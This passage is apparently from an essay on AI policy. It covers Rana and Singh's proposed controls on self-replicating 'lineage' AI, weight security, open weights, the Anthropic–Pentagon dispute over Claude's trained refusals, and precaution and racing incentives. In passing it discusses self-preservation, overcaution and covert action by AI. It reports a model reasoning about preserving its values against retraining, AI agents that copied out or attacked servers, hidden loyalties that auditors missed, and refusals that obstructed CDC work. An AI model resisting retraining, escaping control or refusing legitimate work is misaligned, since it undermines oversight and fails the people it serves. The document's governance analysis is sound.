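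For control of copying, the most detailed proposal comes from Rana and Singh, who want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions.
- Something varies these, such as rewriting, retraining or merging models.
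- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or the ability to avoid detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites and tests its own descendants, clearly has the second, third and fourth of these properties. So does an ordinary company that keeps its best agents' prompts and discards the rest, so a regulator who counted properties would flag much of the software industry. Access to outside computers and copying without human involvement should trigger the strictest controls.

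Rana and Singh would make developers of high-impact agents keep a record of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and merged models. No agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these rules, which they call thresholds, are prohibitions or requirements with no number that separates a safe system from a dangerous one. They would also require agents to run in isolated environments. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents too, so regulators would need to test whether the isolation works.

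Existing laws cover part of this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its preamble, which isn't binding, lists models that copy themselves among the risks to watch. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model that escapes its developer's control. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a law covering only released products would have missed most of them.

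### Measures against misuse

Someone who worries mainly about bad people will want to keep dangerous abilities away from them. A company can offer its strongest hacking or biology tools only to vetted customers, and close the accounts of those who abuse them. Neither step works against someone who steals the model's weights, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it in private. Companies therefore have to guard the weights against their own staff as well as outsiders. They could require two people to approve any copying of weights or change to training data, which would also make it harder for one employee to give a model a hidden loyalty.

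California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and it shields certain employees who report dangers. The federal Economic Espionage Act of 1996 already makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government.

Liability makes a seller pay for harm its product causes. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged that users and the public are most exposed to AI's risks, and that developers and governments are most responsible for dealing with them. Liability gives developers a financial reason to avoid harming people who never bought their product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and gives member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Lawsuits will do little to deter a hostile state or a terrorist, though they may make companies more careful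 about whom they supply.

Rules on weapons apply whatever tools people use. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development of biological weapons since 1975, and that includes designing one with a chatbot. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check that new weapons comply with international law, but the United States never ratified it. The EU's AI Act, the best-known law on AI, exempts systems used only for military purposes, even though armies could do the most damage with AI.

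### Open weights: more defenders and more attackers

Publishing a model's weights means that no company or government can decide alone who may use it. Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its servers because it had an open-weight model to turn to, and outside researchers depend on such models for many experiments on hidden behaviour. But a developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to monitor users or close their accounts.

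Suppose 10,000 groups have a model that could help kill thousands of people, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of using it to try. The chance that at least one tries is about 9.5% a year, compared with 0.01% if only ten groups have the model. But with 10,000 groups, an attacker faces thousands of others with equally good tools, while with ten, almost everyone is defenceless.

The case for open weights is much stronger for some abilities than for others, depending on how much the same model helps defenders. Programmers can use a model that finds security flaws to fix them before criminals exploit them, at least in software that somebody still maintains. A model that helps design a virus helps defenders much less, because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the virus spreads.

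Open weights also remove an obstacle to feral AI. A model on a company's servers would have to secretly copy its own weights off them before it could run elsewhere, whereas an agent based on an open model could simply download a copy. The revocable signatures that Rana and Singh propose would fail here too, because nobody can revoke a file on someone else's computer.

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take them back once they are published. This is a reason to test a model before releasing its weights, including after retraining it to remove its refusals, and to give defenders early access, but not to keep every model secret forever. The AI Act takes a middle course by exempting open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

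### Central control: a slower race and a stronger ruler

If a government allowed only one or two organisations to build the most powerful AI, they would have less reason to rush, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. This appeals to people who fear misalignment, but people who fear misuse worry that concentrating control of AI would make a coup easier.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote a warning from Friederich, Boudry's co-author, that people with a near-monopoly on obedient, highly capable AI might have "power that is far superior to that provided by any technology today". They doubt anyone could be trusted with such power. They also see little safety in wider access, because anyone with such an AI could try to use it to subjugate everyone else.

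The experts in the 2025 survey estimated that ordinary safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by about ten percentage points on average, and from concentrated power by about seven. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks have more room to fall, but concentrated power started out as the larger risk and still fell less. One expert's explanation was that the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which helps them stay ahead. The difference is small and the estimates are rough, but they count against reducing racing by concentrating power further.

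AI developers can follow common safety rules without having a single owner, just as competing airlines follow the same aviation standards. Governments could license several developers under the same rules and have a body that none of them controls inspect them. Changes to a powerful model's instructions could require approval from two independent organisations. This requirement would delay urgent changes, and the organisations might collude, but anyone plotting to misuse the model would have to win over more people.

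### Obedience: the Pentagon and Anthropic

An AI that does exactly what it is told has no agenda of its own, but it will serve a tyrant as readily as anyone else. One that refuses to help a tyrant needs a standard for when to refuse. That standard will usually come from its developer, and it may be wrong, or the model may misapply it. A model that cares about its values may also reason about how to keep them, as GLM-5.3 did when it considered its own future training. But a model could refuse to plan a massacre and still let its owners switch it off or retrain it. Such a model would be much safer than one that fights for its values, though a tyrant who controlled its training could remove the refusals.

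A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made this a practical problem. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

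On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk.

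Two courts have since ruled under different laws. In August, the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges upheld Claude's exclusion under a broader procurement law. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that the court probably will.

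#### Promises and trained refusals

The courts described Claude's limits differently. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two military limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The D.C. Circuit majority focused on Claude's training, through which Anthropic gives the model values and disables tasks such as making biological weapons. It noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

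One of those occasions involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The record contained no sign of malice. Refusals like these can obstruct legitimate work, because a public health agency has good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger.

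A contractual limit leaves the AI obedient and relies on the customer to keep a promise the company can't check. A trained refusal works even if nobody is watching, but the appeal ruling makes it legally risky for a supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law was meant for deliberate subversion and deception, not for a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions.

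The government argues, with some force, that a commander needs to know a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A company able to train a model to refuse could also train it to be secretly loyal. The California judge answered that the department tests each model before using it. Such tests offer limited reassurance, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed to find a narrow loyalty by questioning a model. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. The danger of hidden loyalties is therefore a poor reason to exclude a supplier that announced its limits in advance, though it does justify inspecting every supplier's models.

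One weakness of an announced limit is that the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeal ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other firms read the ruling the same way, few will set limits.

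Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law, or by forbidding suppliers to impose them. Either way, elected legislators would decide, and the same rule would bind every supplier. Neither law would protect anyone from a government that ignored it. A trained refusal would be most valuable against such a government, which would also have the strongest reason to remove it.

### How much precaution?

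Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the three scientists who warned about evolvable AI, want regulators to act before the danger is certain. In their reply to Boudry, they invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. They go further and argue that when human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

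Boudry answers that precaution can kill people too. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuel smoke, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He also cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although by his account it prevented more clots than it caused. He allows for what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "anti-catastrophe principle" for terrible and irreversible harms. But he doubts that AI engineers are the right experts to judge whether AI poses such a harm, because the answer depends on what it means to have goals, which psychologists and biologists have studied for longer.

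Boudry's examples count against the stronger rule more than against the Rio Declaration, which covers only measures that are worth their cost. Suppose a collapse would cost $10 trillion. A ban that costs $1 billion a year is worth it if it lowers the yearly chance of collapse by more than one in 10,000. A halt to all AI development that costs $1 trillion a year would have to lower that chance by more than ten percentage points. So people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on the $1 billion ban.

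Boudry does agree with the three scientists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The ban would block few useful products, since few need to copy themselves without permission.

Planning for the worst outcome also doesn't help regulators choose when every option could end terribly. At worst, publishing all weights might lead to an engineered plague, and central control might lead to a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Regulators have to compare how likely these outcomes are, even if their estimates are poor.

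### Measures that serve both pictures

Several other measures would be worthwhile whichever danger is greater. Good security for weights stops a spy from stealing a model and makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats theft and self-copying as the same kind of problem, listing models that copy themselves out among the insider threats companies should guard against.

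Monitoring also helps against both threats. Software can detect an agent probing another company's servers whether or not a criminal sent it there. The ancestry records that Rana and Singh want for spotting evolution would also help investigators find out who tampered with a model and when. Checks on training data could catch both attempts to plant a loyalty and careless examples that would make a model deceptive.

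Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models more robust, controlling them from outside, and above all governing them well. A robust model keeps to its training under unusual conditions, including when a user tries to trick it, as the spies tricked Claude. Outside control means limiting what an AI can do and supervising what it does, without assuming that its aims are good. This helps against a misaligned AI, and also against an obedient AI that people are misusing, unless those people run the controls.

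Securing an AI's weights, however well, does not protect people from the owner of those weights. A government could find its critics by searching records of what people ask an AI. Companies should therefore keep such records only as long as they need them, and someone outside the company should be able to see who has read them.

### How rivalry feeds both dangers

All these measures cost time or money, and competitors can gain by skipping them. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend three months testing a new model. The table gives one company's profit, in arbitrary units:

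| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 5 |
| Company skips testing | 14 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by skipping the tests. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them and each earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. The table leaves out the public, which bears much of the risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem among real developers. A developer that slows down takes on all the resulting losses, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

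Companies in a hurry skip tests, which makes them more likely to release a model with motives nobody noticed. They also neglect the security of their weights, which makes the weights easier to steal. Competition for customers can weaken limits on misuse too, since a company that refuses a government's demand may lose the contract to one that accepts. States put similar competitive pressure on each other. A general who expects an enemy to have autonomous weapons will want them too, and will have less patience with a supplier's doubts about whether they work.

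With a fine of 5 for skipping the tests, a company that skipped would earn 9 if the other tested and 2 if it didn't, compared with 10 and 5 for testing, so each company would test whatever the other did. But the fine has to apply to both. A rival in a country without the fine will skip the tests and earn 14, while the company that obeys the law will earn 5 and soon ask its government to repeal the fine.

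Governments would therefore have to agree on common rules and check that others were keeping them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without learning much about the models inside. They would need far more access to check a model's training or hidden loyalties, and each government would suspect foreign inspectors of trying to steal the weights.
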